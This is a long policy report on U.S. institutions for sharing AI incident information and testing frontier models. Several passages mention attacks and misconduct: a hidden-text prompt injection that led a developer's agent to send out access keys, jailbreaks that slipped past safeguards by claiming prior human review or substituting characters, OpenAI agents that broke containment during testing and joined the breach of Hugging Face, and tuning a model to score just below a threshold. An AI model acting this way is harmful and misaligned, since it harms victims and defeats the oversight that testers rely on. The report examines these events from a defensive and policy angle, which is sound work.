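### CISA's playbook

Developers can already report attacks on AI systems to CISA through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments for planning and coordinating cyber defense. In 2024 the collaborative held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through how they would handle a hypothetical attack involving AI.

The exercises brought together industry, federal agencies and international partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, they examined how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, what information participants could share, and where response plans needed work. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators adopting AI tested a draft playbook. CISA published the finished version in January 2025.

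The process in CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) would work roughly as follows in the invented water-utility case, where hidden text on a web page tricked a developer's agent into sending out access keys.

1. **The developer submits what it knows.** It emails the Collaborative or fills in an encrypted web form, in which case it also emails its contact there. A checklist asks how it detected the attack, which model and outside systems are involved, who is affected, what it has done so far and how confident it is. CISA accepts incomplete answers, so the developer could send the page's address and the hidden text before it knew who wrote them.
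2. **A label limits who may see the information.** The Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that security teams use worldwide, tells recipients how far they may pass something on.
3. **CISA checks and combines the reports.** Its analysts sort the submission, try to confirm it, compare it with what others have sent and remove identifying details. They might find that the outside server had already turned up in an attack on a hospital.
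4. **CISA passes on the result.** Depending on the label, recipients can include companies, federal and state agencies, and foreign partners. Water utilities could get the server's address without learning which developer had reported it.
5. **CISA chooses a defensive action.** It can find and notify victims, publish advice, share tools for detecting the attack, or work with others to disrupt the attacker's servers. Here it would probably start by calling the software firm whose network the agent had entered.

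Every step is voluntary, and the fact sheet sets no deadlines. The process would still have advantages over the California report described earlier, because it calls for technical details that defenders can use, accepts partial information, and ends with someone deciding what to do.

However, the playbook covers much less of what went wrong in 2026. It excludes "AI safety topics", which it describes as risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and tells companies to handle these through their own procedures. Its checklist is also designed for attacks by malicious outsiders, with questions about the attacker's identity, tools and attempts to hide evidence. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had to list its own agents as the attacker. Hugging Face could have filled in the form more easily, and CISA might then have helped look for the source.

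The federal guidance of October 2026 instead directs voluntary reports of control incidents to CAISI and the NSA. Still, the Collaborative remained active in 2026. In May, Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, described it as one of the existing partnerships through which the agency wanted to work more closely with industry, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*.

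### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A company's lawyers have several reasons to worry about sharing information, and Congress tried to remove most of those reasons in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The table draws on the fact sheet and on *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

| What could go wrong | What the Act provides |
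|---|---|
| Competitors who exchange information face an antitrust case | An exemption for exchanging cybersecurity information |
| Someone sues over how a company monitored its systems or what it shared | Protection from liability, if the company follows the Act's requirements |
| A journalist or a rival requests the information from the government | An exemption from federal, state and local public-records laws |
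| Sharing costs the company its legal privilege or trade secrets | The information keeps both protections |
| A regulator uses the information against the company | A ban on using it in regulatory enforcement |

The Act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules, as CNA notes.

But it covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator, such as the address of a malicious server, helps identify an attack or a weakness. A defensive measure, such as a filter, stops an attack. According to the fact sheet, information about AI is protected only if it fits one of these terms.

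The Act clearly covers the address of the server in the water-utility case. It might cover a jailbreak, if a court accepted that a jailbreak describes a way to defeat a security control. It probably does not cover a test result showing that a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, or an account of why a model kept submitting visa forms. So the Act may cover much of what Forum members share about threats and vulnerabilities but little of what they share about capabilities of concern. That gap would be a good reason for the Forum to have built its own antitrust safeguards.

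Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | Extended |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed again |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Extended |
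| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Extended again |

The February law applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The Senate approved the latest extension 90 to 6 in August as part of a temporary funding bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*. These votes don't suggest much opposition to the Act itself. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the obstacle to a longer renewal has been Rand Paul, the chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants the renewal to address free speech concerns.

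The House's annual defense bill would extend the cyber sharing law through 2035, as industry groups want. The same section would define AI in the statute and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But by early November the Senate had not started debating its version, and the midterm elections have made the bill's future more uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

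People disagree about how much damage a lapse in the Act does. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*, Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable expects a return to "lots of legal vetting", with reviews that could take months or years. Wiley Rein credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to the Salt Typhoon campaign. Companies and the FBI worked together on that response, and information went to 80 other countries. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the 2025 lapse appears to have had limited effect on sharing.

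Both can be true, because a company that expects Congress to restore its protection within weeks has little reason to end existing arrangements but more reason to postpone new ones. Nearly all arrangements for sharing information about frontier models are new. Anyone designing an AI-ISAC in 2026 had to plan for the possibility that its main legal protection would expire before the center opened.

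Still, legal protection does not make companies share. The Act requires Homeland Security to run a system for exchanging indicators. CISA runs this system, called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators between computers automatically. In September 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. Participation in 2022 was the lowest since 2017. The inspector general found that one important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

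The Act was fully in force during those years, so its absence cannot explain the fall. The system depended heavily on one contributor. An AI center with half a dozen developers as members would have a similar weakness, because it would lose much of its usefulness to the others if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped contributing. The decline became known because an inspector had access to the figures, and nobody outside the Forum has comparable access to its exchange.

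### Two councils for critical infrastructure

The 2015 Act is most useful when a company has a specific threat to report. Companies also need somewhere to discuss broader questions with officials, such as what a sector would do if a model found flaws in equipment that every power company uses. For nearly two decades, they held such discussions through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC).

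The Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006. According to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, it brought together the sector coordinating councils, their government counterparts and a cross-sector council. CIPAC was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on open meetings and public records. The Washington research institute FDD (2026) explains that participants could therefore describe a weakness without the press reporting it, and that they worried less about antitrust claims.

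The department renewed CIPAC's charter in November 2024, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Four months later, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem abolished it. FDD (2026) reports that the oil and gas sector then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until the department could restore legal protections.

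This is better evidence that legal protection matters for sharing than the short lapses in the 2015 Act, because a sector that had been sharing stopped and gave the loss of protection as its reason. But it is only one sector, and the abolition also damaged trust, so new rules might not bring everyone back.

The replacement came more than a year later, on July 1, 2026, when Homeland Security announced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils advise the department through CISA's director (Rural Health Information Hub, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience*, 2026). It can operate for two years, and the secretary can then extend it (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*,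 2026).

| | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2006 to March 2025 | Since July 2026, for an initial two years |
| Who chooses the companies' representatives | The companies' own councils | CISA approves nominees and can add its own |
| Open-meeting rules | Exempt | Exempt, but councils can open some meetings |
| Focus on cybersecurity | None in its charter | Can set up groups on particular topics |
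| Protection for participants | Broad, by most accounts | Disputed or undecided |

HIPAA Journal reports that the new body drops the liability protection that had let executives discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. An official told CyberScoop that the administration was still deciding when such protection would apply. The official thought the 2015 Act covered only "one to one" conversations between a company and the government, whereas CIPAC had covered discussions with many participants. But the Act also has an exemption for companies that exchange threat information among themselves, so companies might have more protection than that. A cautious lawyer would still want the protection confirmed in writing before letting a client describe a near-miss to competitors.

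CISA's say over membership could help bring in newcomers, whom an established trade association could leave out under the old system. Some operators had no clear place in that system, and Andersen wanted to "give them a voice". But a company may speak less openly in front of people its regulator has chosen, especially if it has just seen the department abolish the previous council.

AI is not one of the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, so frontier developers have no sector council of their own. A developer may qualify through the information technology sector, but it would share that council with companies whose main concerns are quite different. A report from August 2026 calls for AI to become its own sector, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give developers access to a range of federal services, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure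 sector* (Johnson, 2026). Developers could then form a council like those of the banks and power companies. CISA could more quickly set up a working group on frontier models under ANCHOR-CI.

### Three designs for an AI center

The AI-ISAC is one proposed place to send information about dangerous AI. Policy researchers proposed another in June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts in government, industry and research. They wanted Congress to name a government coordinator to collect evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. The evidence could come from the developer, an outside tester or an independent researcher. The coordinator would judge how serious it was and pass it to "defenders" who could act, such as an agency, another developer or a company that makes synthetic DNA. Some reports would be voluntary, while others could be compulsory.

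Rebecca Hersman proposed an AI threat fusion center in July 2026. Fusion centers, which American police and intelligence agencies have used since the September 11 attacks, give the same analysts access to information from several organizations. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that developers understand their models, but knowledge of who wants to misuse them remains "locked behind highly classified walls". In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a jailbreak that the company considered minor, then let them return at the end of the month. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, without an agreed set of facts.

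The table compares the general forms of the three designs.

| | Private ISAC | Government clearing house | Threat fusion center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Member companies | An agency named by Congress | Government, with developers taking part |
| Main input | Threats and weaknesses members have seen | Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability | Secret intelligence and developers' technical knowledge |
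| Main output | Warnings to members | Reports to those who can prepare defenses | A joint view of who might misuse a model, and how |
| Main advantage | Companies speak freely | A named official must follow up | Officials and developers work from the same facts |
| Main drawback | Government may hear nothing | Reports may be too many or too few | Few people can see the material |

Suppose a developer finds, halfway through training, that a model can help a moderately skilled biologist make a virus more dangerous. It could warn other developers through an ISAC, since their next models might have the same ability. A clearing house could also alert health officials and the companies that make DNA to order, and those companies might tighten their checks before the model came out. An analyst in a fusion center might know that a particular foreign laboratory had been looking for this kind of help.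 The developer could then watch for that laboratory's accounts instead of refusing every biologist.

Hersman is right that sharing classified information is needed more in biology than in cybersecurity. Cyberattacks happen daily, so defenders can learn from unclassified examples. Biological attacks are rare, and much of what governments know about them is secret. She says government and industry have no established way to share such information.

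In July 2026 the White House opened Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may report the same one. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps get the most urgent flaws fixed, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that participation is voluntary and that the White House declined to say which companies had joined.

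Gold Eagle shows that officials can set up a clearing house quickly when they want one. Trump had ordered it only in June, while the Action Plan's center had been under discussion for a year. But Gold Eagle handles flaws that models find in other people's software, and does not collect evidence that a model is dangerous or that an agent has broken its rules. It also relies on the 2015 Act. According to Federal News Network, industry groups told House leaders in July that the administration considered the program "fundamentally at risk" if the Act lapsed.

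A private AI-ISAC would add the least, because the Forum already brings most leading American developers together. It would be simpler for the Forum to admit the missing companies and send CAISI an anonymized summary of what members share. Members might share less if they knew officials would read the summaries, which is why the Forum argues for keeping exchanges separate from reporting duties. A promise not to use the summaries for enforcement would help, but it would need a firmer legal basis than a committee's recommendation.

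The clearing house deals with a bigger gap, since no American official is currently responsible for deciding who should hear about a dangerous ability. Its weakness is that developers can only report abilities they have tested for, and tests for autonomy or deception are still much less settled than tests for software flaws. The fusion center would be the slowest to build and the hardest to staff, so it makes most sense for a few threats where secret information would change what a developer does.

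For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness, where response playbooks ranked third. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services such as testing, but this would give them little reason to favor playbooks.

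Based on the ranking, CISA's existing playbook seems the place to start. The agency could remove the playbook's exclusion of AI safety, add questions for a developer whose own agent caused the incident, and run a third exercise based on the Hugging Face breach. These changes would require staff time and some agreement with CAISI and the NSA about who receives what information, but no new institution.

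## Classified testing of models and the unpublished federal framework

Testing a model before its release may show officials what it can do before it harms anyone, while incident reports and response playbooks are used after something has gone wrong. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had agreements for such testing since 2024. In the summer of 2026, the White House added a second arrangement, for models with advanced hacking abilities, and showed its terms only to companies it chose.

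### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) counted every major American developer as a participant, but Meta was not among the five.

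The agreements are voluntary. A developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model, and sometimes to a version with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. With them in place, a tester who asks for help with a weapon mostly measures how well the model refuses. Reducing them lets the tester measure how much help the model could give someone who steals its weights or finds a reliable jailbreak. By comparing the two versions, CAISI can see how much of the model's safety depends on its safeguards.

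By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The count does not show how many led a developer to change or delay anything, but CAISI's work led to changes in at least one case. Its testing with Anthropic revealed that people could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or by substituting characters in the text. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

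That kind of flaw is fairly easy to fix, because the tester can show the developer the exact prompt. The developer can run the prompt, change the model and run it again. Some of CAISI's tests do not allow this.

### Why some tests are classified

Under the May agreements, CAISI can test models in classified environments, meaning facilities and computer systems approved for secret information.

Suppose an expert at a weapons laboratory wants to know whether a model could help a foreign state build a nuclear weapon. Textbook questions would tell her little, so she would ask about a step that she knows has defeated earlier attempts, and she would need the correct solution to mark the answer. A reader would learn from her question which step is hard, and from her answer key how to get past it. The transcript could also be dangerous, because a model might piece together a plausible guess from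 public sources, and that guess becomes far more valuable once an expert has marked it correct.

Testing a model's hacking or biology skills raises the same problem, because the test itself can contain sensitive information. A realistic hacking test might use a software flaw the NSA has found but not disclosed, or copy the layout of a network the military defends. A biology test might reveal which change would make a virus spread more easily.

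The expert can't type such questions into the developer's ordinary service, because the company's staff could read them in the logs. The developer may therefore learn that its model gave serious help with weapons design but not what the expert asked or what the model answered, which makes the finding hard to act on. The company could make the model refuse a wide range of physics questions, but this would annoy students and might still miss the dangerous question. It could also adjust the model and ask for another test, but it would learn only whether the result had improved. The developer could fix the problem faster if the agency could write a tear line naming the general subject, or if a few of the developer's engineers had clearances and could read the questions.

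Testers also have a scientific reason to hide their questions. A published test can end up in the text that developers use to train models, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. In July 2026 NIST began a testing program that uses sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI, shows how much a tester can publish while withholding the questions. It covers chemistry that people could use for either good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the number of questions (600), the subjects and the main results. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best at about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a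 question could serve a harmful purpose. A developer can learn this about its model without seeing any of the questions.

### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI's staff know how to measure a model, but most of them presumably could not tell whether an answer about warhead design was right. For that expertise, CAISI relies on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024 and CAISI chairs. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

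Each member contributes expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. The members develop tests together, assess risks to national security and hold red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model do what it shouldn't. NIST's announcement does not specify which member handles which subject, so the right-hand column below is inferred from what each agency normally does.

| Founding member | Probable contribution |
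|---|---|
| CAISI, as chair | Access to models through its agreements; methods of measurement |
| Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories | Knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons; secure facilities and computing |
| Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA | Knowledge of military uses, codes and hacking |
| Department of Homeland Security, including CISA | Knowledge of attacks on critical infrastructure |
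| National Institutes of Health | Knowledge of biology and disease |

This arrangement should spare a developer from negotiating separately with a weapons laboratory, the NSA and a health agency. It also lets specialists test a model in their own field without each agency having to learn to run one.

The taskforce's published role is testing and research. Its members would be well placed to advise on an incident such as an agent designing a pathogen, but NIST's announcement does not assign them that role. The federal guidance on control incidents directs developers to CAISI and the NSA, which both belong to the taskforce, so a report could reach the right specialist if someone at either agency passed it on.

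### The June order

President Trump signed the executive order on AI security on June 2, 2026. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had invited AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). When he postponed it, he said he did not want the government to slow innovation.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they also had to produce a voluntary framework through which developers could show such models to the government early.

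The order gives CAISI no task of its own, but it requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a virus more dangerous would not be covered. CAISI's agreements would remain the main route for testing such a model before release.

In the White House text, the framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", which get early access to strengthen their defenses. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release typically follows that phase, so the public may wait considerably longer than a month. News reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

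The order is public and the framework isn't, so outsiders know what the framework was supposed to contain but not what it does contain.

| Subject | What the order establishes | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials | The benchmark and the threshold, both classified |
| How long officials have | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Whether they can ask for more time |
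| Protection for the developer | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure | The terms themselves |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | How a company qualifies |
| A worrying result | No mandatory license or permit | What officials ask for, and what happens if a developer refuses |

The gap over trusted partners matters to many companies besides developers, because a bank or utility with early access to a model can look for weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get the same model. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

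A developer that declined to take part would break no rule in the order, but it would know that in June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Developers were already cooperating with federal reviews before the framework existed. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google gave officials early access to another model that month, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

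GPT-5.6 also shows the limits of such reviews. Two days after its release, a version of it took part in the breach of Hugging Face. The government may have judged the model's hacking ability accurately, but the failure was in how OpenAI contained its own tests, which a review of the finished model would not necessarily examine. The prototype that did most of the hacking might never have come up for review, because the 30-day period depends on a planned release.

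### Who has read the framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But the next day Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. Both accounts could be accurate if the draft was vague or the agencies changed it afterwards.

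The White House showed the framework to companies on August 4. Fortune reported that the attendees included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), those who attended agreed to the proposed arrangement. Forlini's sources described the text under review as a "current draft", so it may have changed again since.

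According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, were largely left out of the preview. The commercial complaint is that companies that have read the rules can plan a release around them and tell customers when to expect it, while others must decide whether to join the process without knowing how long it takes or who would see their models.

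As of September 10, the White House had not published the framework or said when it would. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither officials nor companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive", and no participant has publicly shared much more than that.

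### The dispute over secrecy

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public "has a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". Groups on the left and right have made the same demand, according to Stan. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The day after the August meeting, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress had attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

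The administration has said little to defend keeping the framework unpublished. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Many unclassified government documents go unpublished, but that doesn't explain why this one is withheld. Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, came closer to giving a reason at a security conference in August. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he argued that frequent private conversations with AI executives do more to prevent crises than regulation would, because nobody knows where the technology is going. When a reporter asked how the government would stop a developer from building something dangerous, he declined to list the government's tools.

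Alm's argument supports keeping the rules flexible, but an agency can publish rules and still update them. Secrecy also makes the private conversations he describes less equal, because a developer that doesn't know what the government might do next has a strong incentive to agree with whatever officials suggest.

A Semafor columnist made a better case for secrecy than the officials did. He agreed with critics that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but he thought the framework's real use was to give the government early knowledge of what models will soon be able to do, which could help it with cyberattacks and defense. A government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

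He is right about the tests. A list of the NSA's hacking tasks would show foreign intelligence services which attacks the agency considers difficult and perhaps which defenses it doubts. The threshold is also sensitive, because a developer that knew it exactly could tune a model to score just below it. Car crash tests are a poor comparison because publishing the test speed does not help anyone cause a crash.

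His argument does not apply to the procedure. Knowing how long a review lasts, which office receives the model or what happens when a developer disagrees with the result would not help anyone attack a power station. The order itself makes this distinction by classifying the benchmarking process but not the framework.

| Kind of information | Case for secrecy | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test content: questions, answers, threshold | Strong, because it could help attackers or let developers train for the test | Developers may not know what to fix |
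| Procedure: eligibility, timing, confidentiality terms, how officials choose partners | Weak, apart from a few details | Smaller developers can't plan, and nobody can check that companies get equal treatment |
| Results: which models officials reviewed, and what they found | Depends on the finding | Outsiders can't tell whether a review changed anything |

Some procedural details deserve protection. Thieves could use a full list of trusted partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model. The White House could withhold the names and publish the selection criteria, which would address most complaints about unfairness.

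Test results are harder to publish safely, because a finding such as "this model can break into most hospital networks" would help criminals as well as hospitals. A tester can wait until the hospitals have fixed the flaws, or describe what the model can do without explaining how, as Scale did with chemistry. CAISI used to publish reports on how models performed, so it evidently thought results could be published safely. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

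### The testers' independence

If outsiders can't see the results, they have to trust the testers, and CAISI is not in a strong position to earn that trust. Congress has not given it permanent legal standing. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after a few months. In November NIST's head was filling in as the center's director.

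The AP story also cites two former officials, speaking anonymously, who said the White House recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. It needs more money because it is allocated only $10 million a year to test the products of some of the world's richest companies.

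Both effects could occur at once, and because the findings are unpublished, outsiders could not tell which was stronger. Even a yearly count of problems found and fixed would help, as it would for the Frontier Model Forum's exchange.

### The request to withhold models from Britain

The UK AI Security Institute provides another check on American testing because it tests many of the same models. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to the AP. It relies on developers' goodwill for access before release, and September 2026 showed that it also relies on the American government's goodwill.

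Politico reported on September 24 that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted time to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

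Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of organizations in the United States. It is not clear whether the White House's request was the reason. De Zoete also said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

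The request to go first has some logic. If a new model can find flaws in the software that federal agencies use, officials will want to fix them before more people can run the model. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software, and their defenders need time too. If a developer gave American officials the full 30 days and then released the model promptly, British testers would have almost no time with it before release, even if no one had refused them access.

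The United States would also lose a second tester's findings, such as the British institute's report of an incident with Claude Mythos 5. When two teams test the same model with different methods, one may catch what the other misses. This matters more when one of the teams is small and has no permanent head.

The request that developers share less with an ally became public at a bad time, a day after Australian officials disclosed the breach of their Medicare portal. The British government responded that such risks "do not stop at national borders".

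The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request by October 11. American developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing the administration, according to a Reuters account of the report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented by then, so the Telegraph's report is the only source for the reversal.

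If the report is right, the change came less than three weeks after the first public account of the request. Officials made the request informally and could repeat it just as easily. Britain would be safer with a written agreement that gave its testers a minimum number of days, and it could offer to share their findings with CAISI.

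## Telecommunications, finance and electricity: councils with cleared members

American telephone companies, banks and electric utilities have long employed people with security clearances so that the government can tell them about threats. Frontier AI developers have asked for something similar. In March 2025 Anthropic called for faster clearances for people in the AI industry, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND. The practice has had mixed results in the older sectors. The arrangement that best fits AI lets a company use classified information without seeing it.

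### Telecommunications

In January 1982 AT&T agreed to break up the Bell System, which ran most American telephone lines. The government had relied on AT&T to keep the lines working in a war or disaster, and would soon have to deal with many companies. President Reagan created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) that September.

The president can appoint up to 30 members to the committee, all senior executives, according to NSTAC's *President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee Fact Sheet* (2023). The committee long ago expanded beyond telephone companies, and a Microsoft vice president, Scott Charney, chaired it in November 2024 (NSTAC, 2024).

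NSTAC works slowly, through studies that take months and end in recommendations the president can ignore. The summary of its November 2024 meeting lists an update on the administration's cybersecurity work and time for public comments (NSTAC, 2025). Members were also studying the minimum security that cloud providers should offer, and the White House had asked them how the country should prepare for quantum computers that can break today's encryption.

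In 1984, on NSTAC's advice, the government opened the National Coordinating Center, where staff from telephone companies and federal agencies work together on outages. After a hurricane, the companies report which lines are down, and officials help repair crews get through roadblocks or find fuel for generators. The center became the sector's ISAC in 2000 and later part of CISA. A few sectors had staff permanently stationed in the federal cybersecurity watch center, according to CISA's archived 2020 page *Information Sharing and Awareness*.

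| | NSTAC | National Coordinating Center |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Senior executives | Operations staff from companies and agencies |
| Typical question | What should federal policy be? | What has failed, and who can fix it? |
| Pace | Months | Minutes to days |
| Result | Reports to the president | Warnings and coordinated repairs |
| Use of secret information | Understanding long-term threats | Acting on a particular threat |

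The two groups need different people. Executives can commit a company to spending money but probably don't know which router has failed, while the network engineers who do know can't change company policy.

AI has had plenty of bodies where officials meet executives, including the Super Intelligence Force and, under the Biden administration, the AI Safety and Security Board. It has no room where developers' engineers sit beside officials. Such a room might have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face took four days after Hugging Face's public notice to match their evidence. An official could have asked every developer on the first day whether the intruders were its agents. OpenAI did not yet know, but the question would have given it a reason to search its logs.

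NSTAC has also lasted far longer than the two Homeland Security boards that lost their members in January 2025. Trump extended it until September 30, 2027 (Friedman, 2025, *Trump executive order renews efforts under national security advisory committee*). Like the Cyber Safety Review Board, NSTAC is based on presidential orders, so its survival shows that a body can outlast changes of president without a statute. But NSTAC doesn't investigate anyone, which gives presidents and companies less reason to want it abolished.

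Telephone companies have a second council, which advises their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. The council's tenth charter began on March 26, 2026, and runs for two years (FCC, 2026). An executive from the equipment maker Ericsson and a national security official from the Justice Department lead the council. The commission can turn some of the council's advice into rules, whereas NSTAC's recommendations depend on an agency being willing and able to act on them.

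The government also tried to use classified information to protect companies without briefing each one. Under a program called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, Homeland Security gave classified threat information to accredited communications companies, as MITRE (2017) describes. These companies could then check their customers' traffic for signs of an attack. A hospital, for example, could benefit from a classified list of malicious addresses without employing anyone cleared to read it.

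The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only about 15 organizations were taking part in October 2022. By then CISA had stopped supplying new classified indicators, a change it made during the COVID-19 pandemic. Attackers change addresses often, so old indicators are of little use, and the lack of new ones probably gave organizations even less reason to join. CISA planned to retire the program in fiscal year 2024 without replacing it, partly because so few had joined, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023).

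### Finance

Banks have two information-sharing centers of very different sizes. One, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), was founded in 1999 and has thousands of members in many countries. It can quickly warn a small credit union about a fraudulent email that a large bank received that morning. But it is poorly suited to discussing classified U.S. information because so many of its members are foreign.

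In 2016 eight of the largest American banks formed the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center. It worked with the Treasury and other agencies, and studied failures that could spread through the whole financial system, such as one caused by an attack on a payment network that all eight banks used. In 2020 it admitted energy companies and became the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk.

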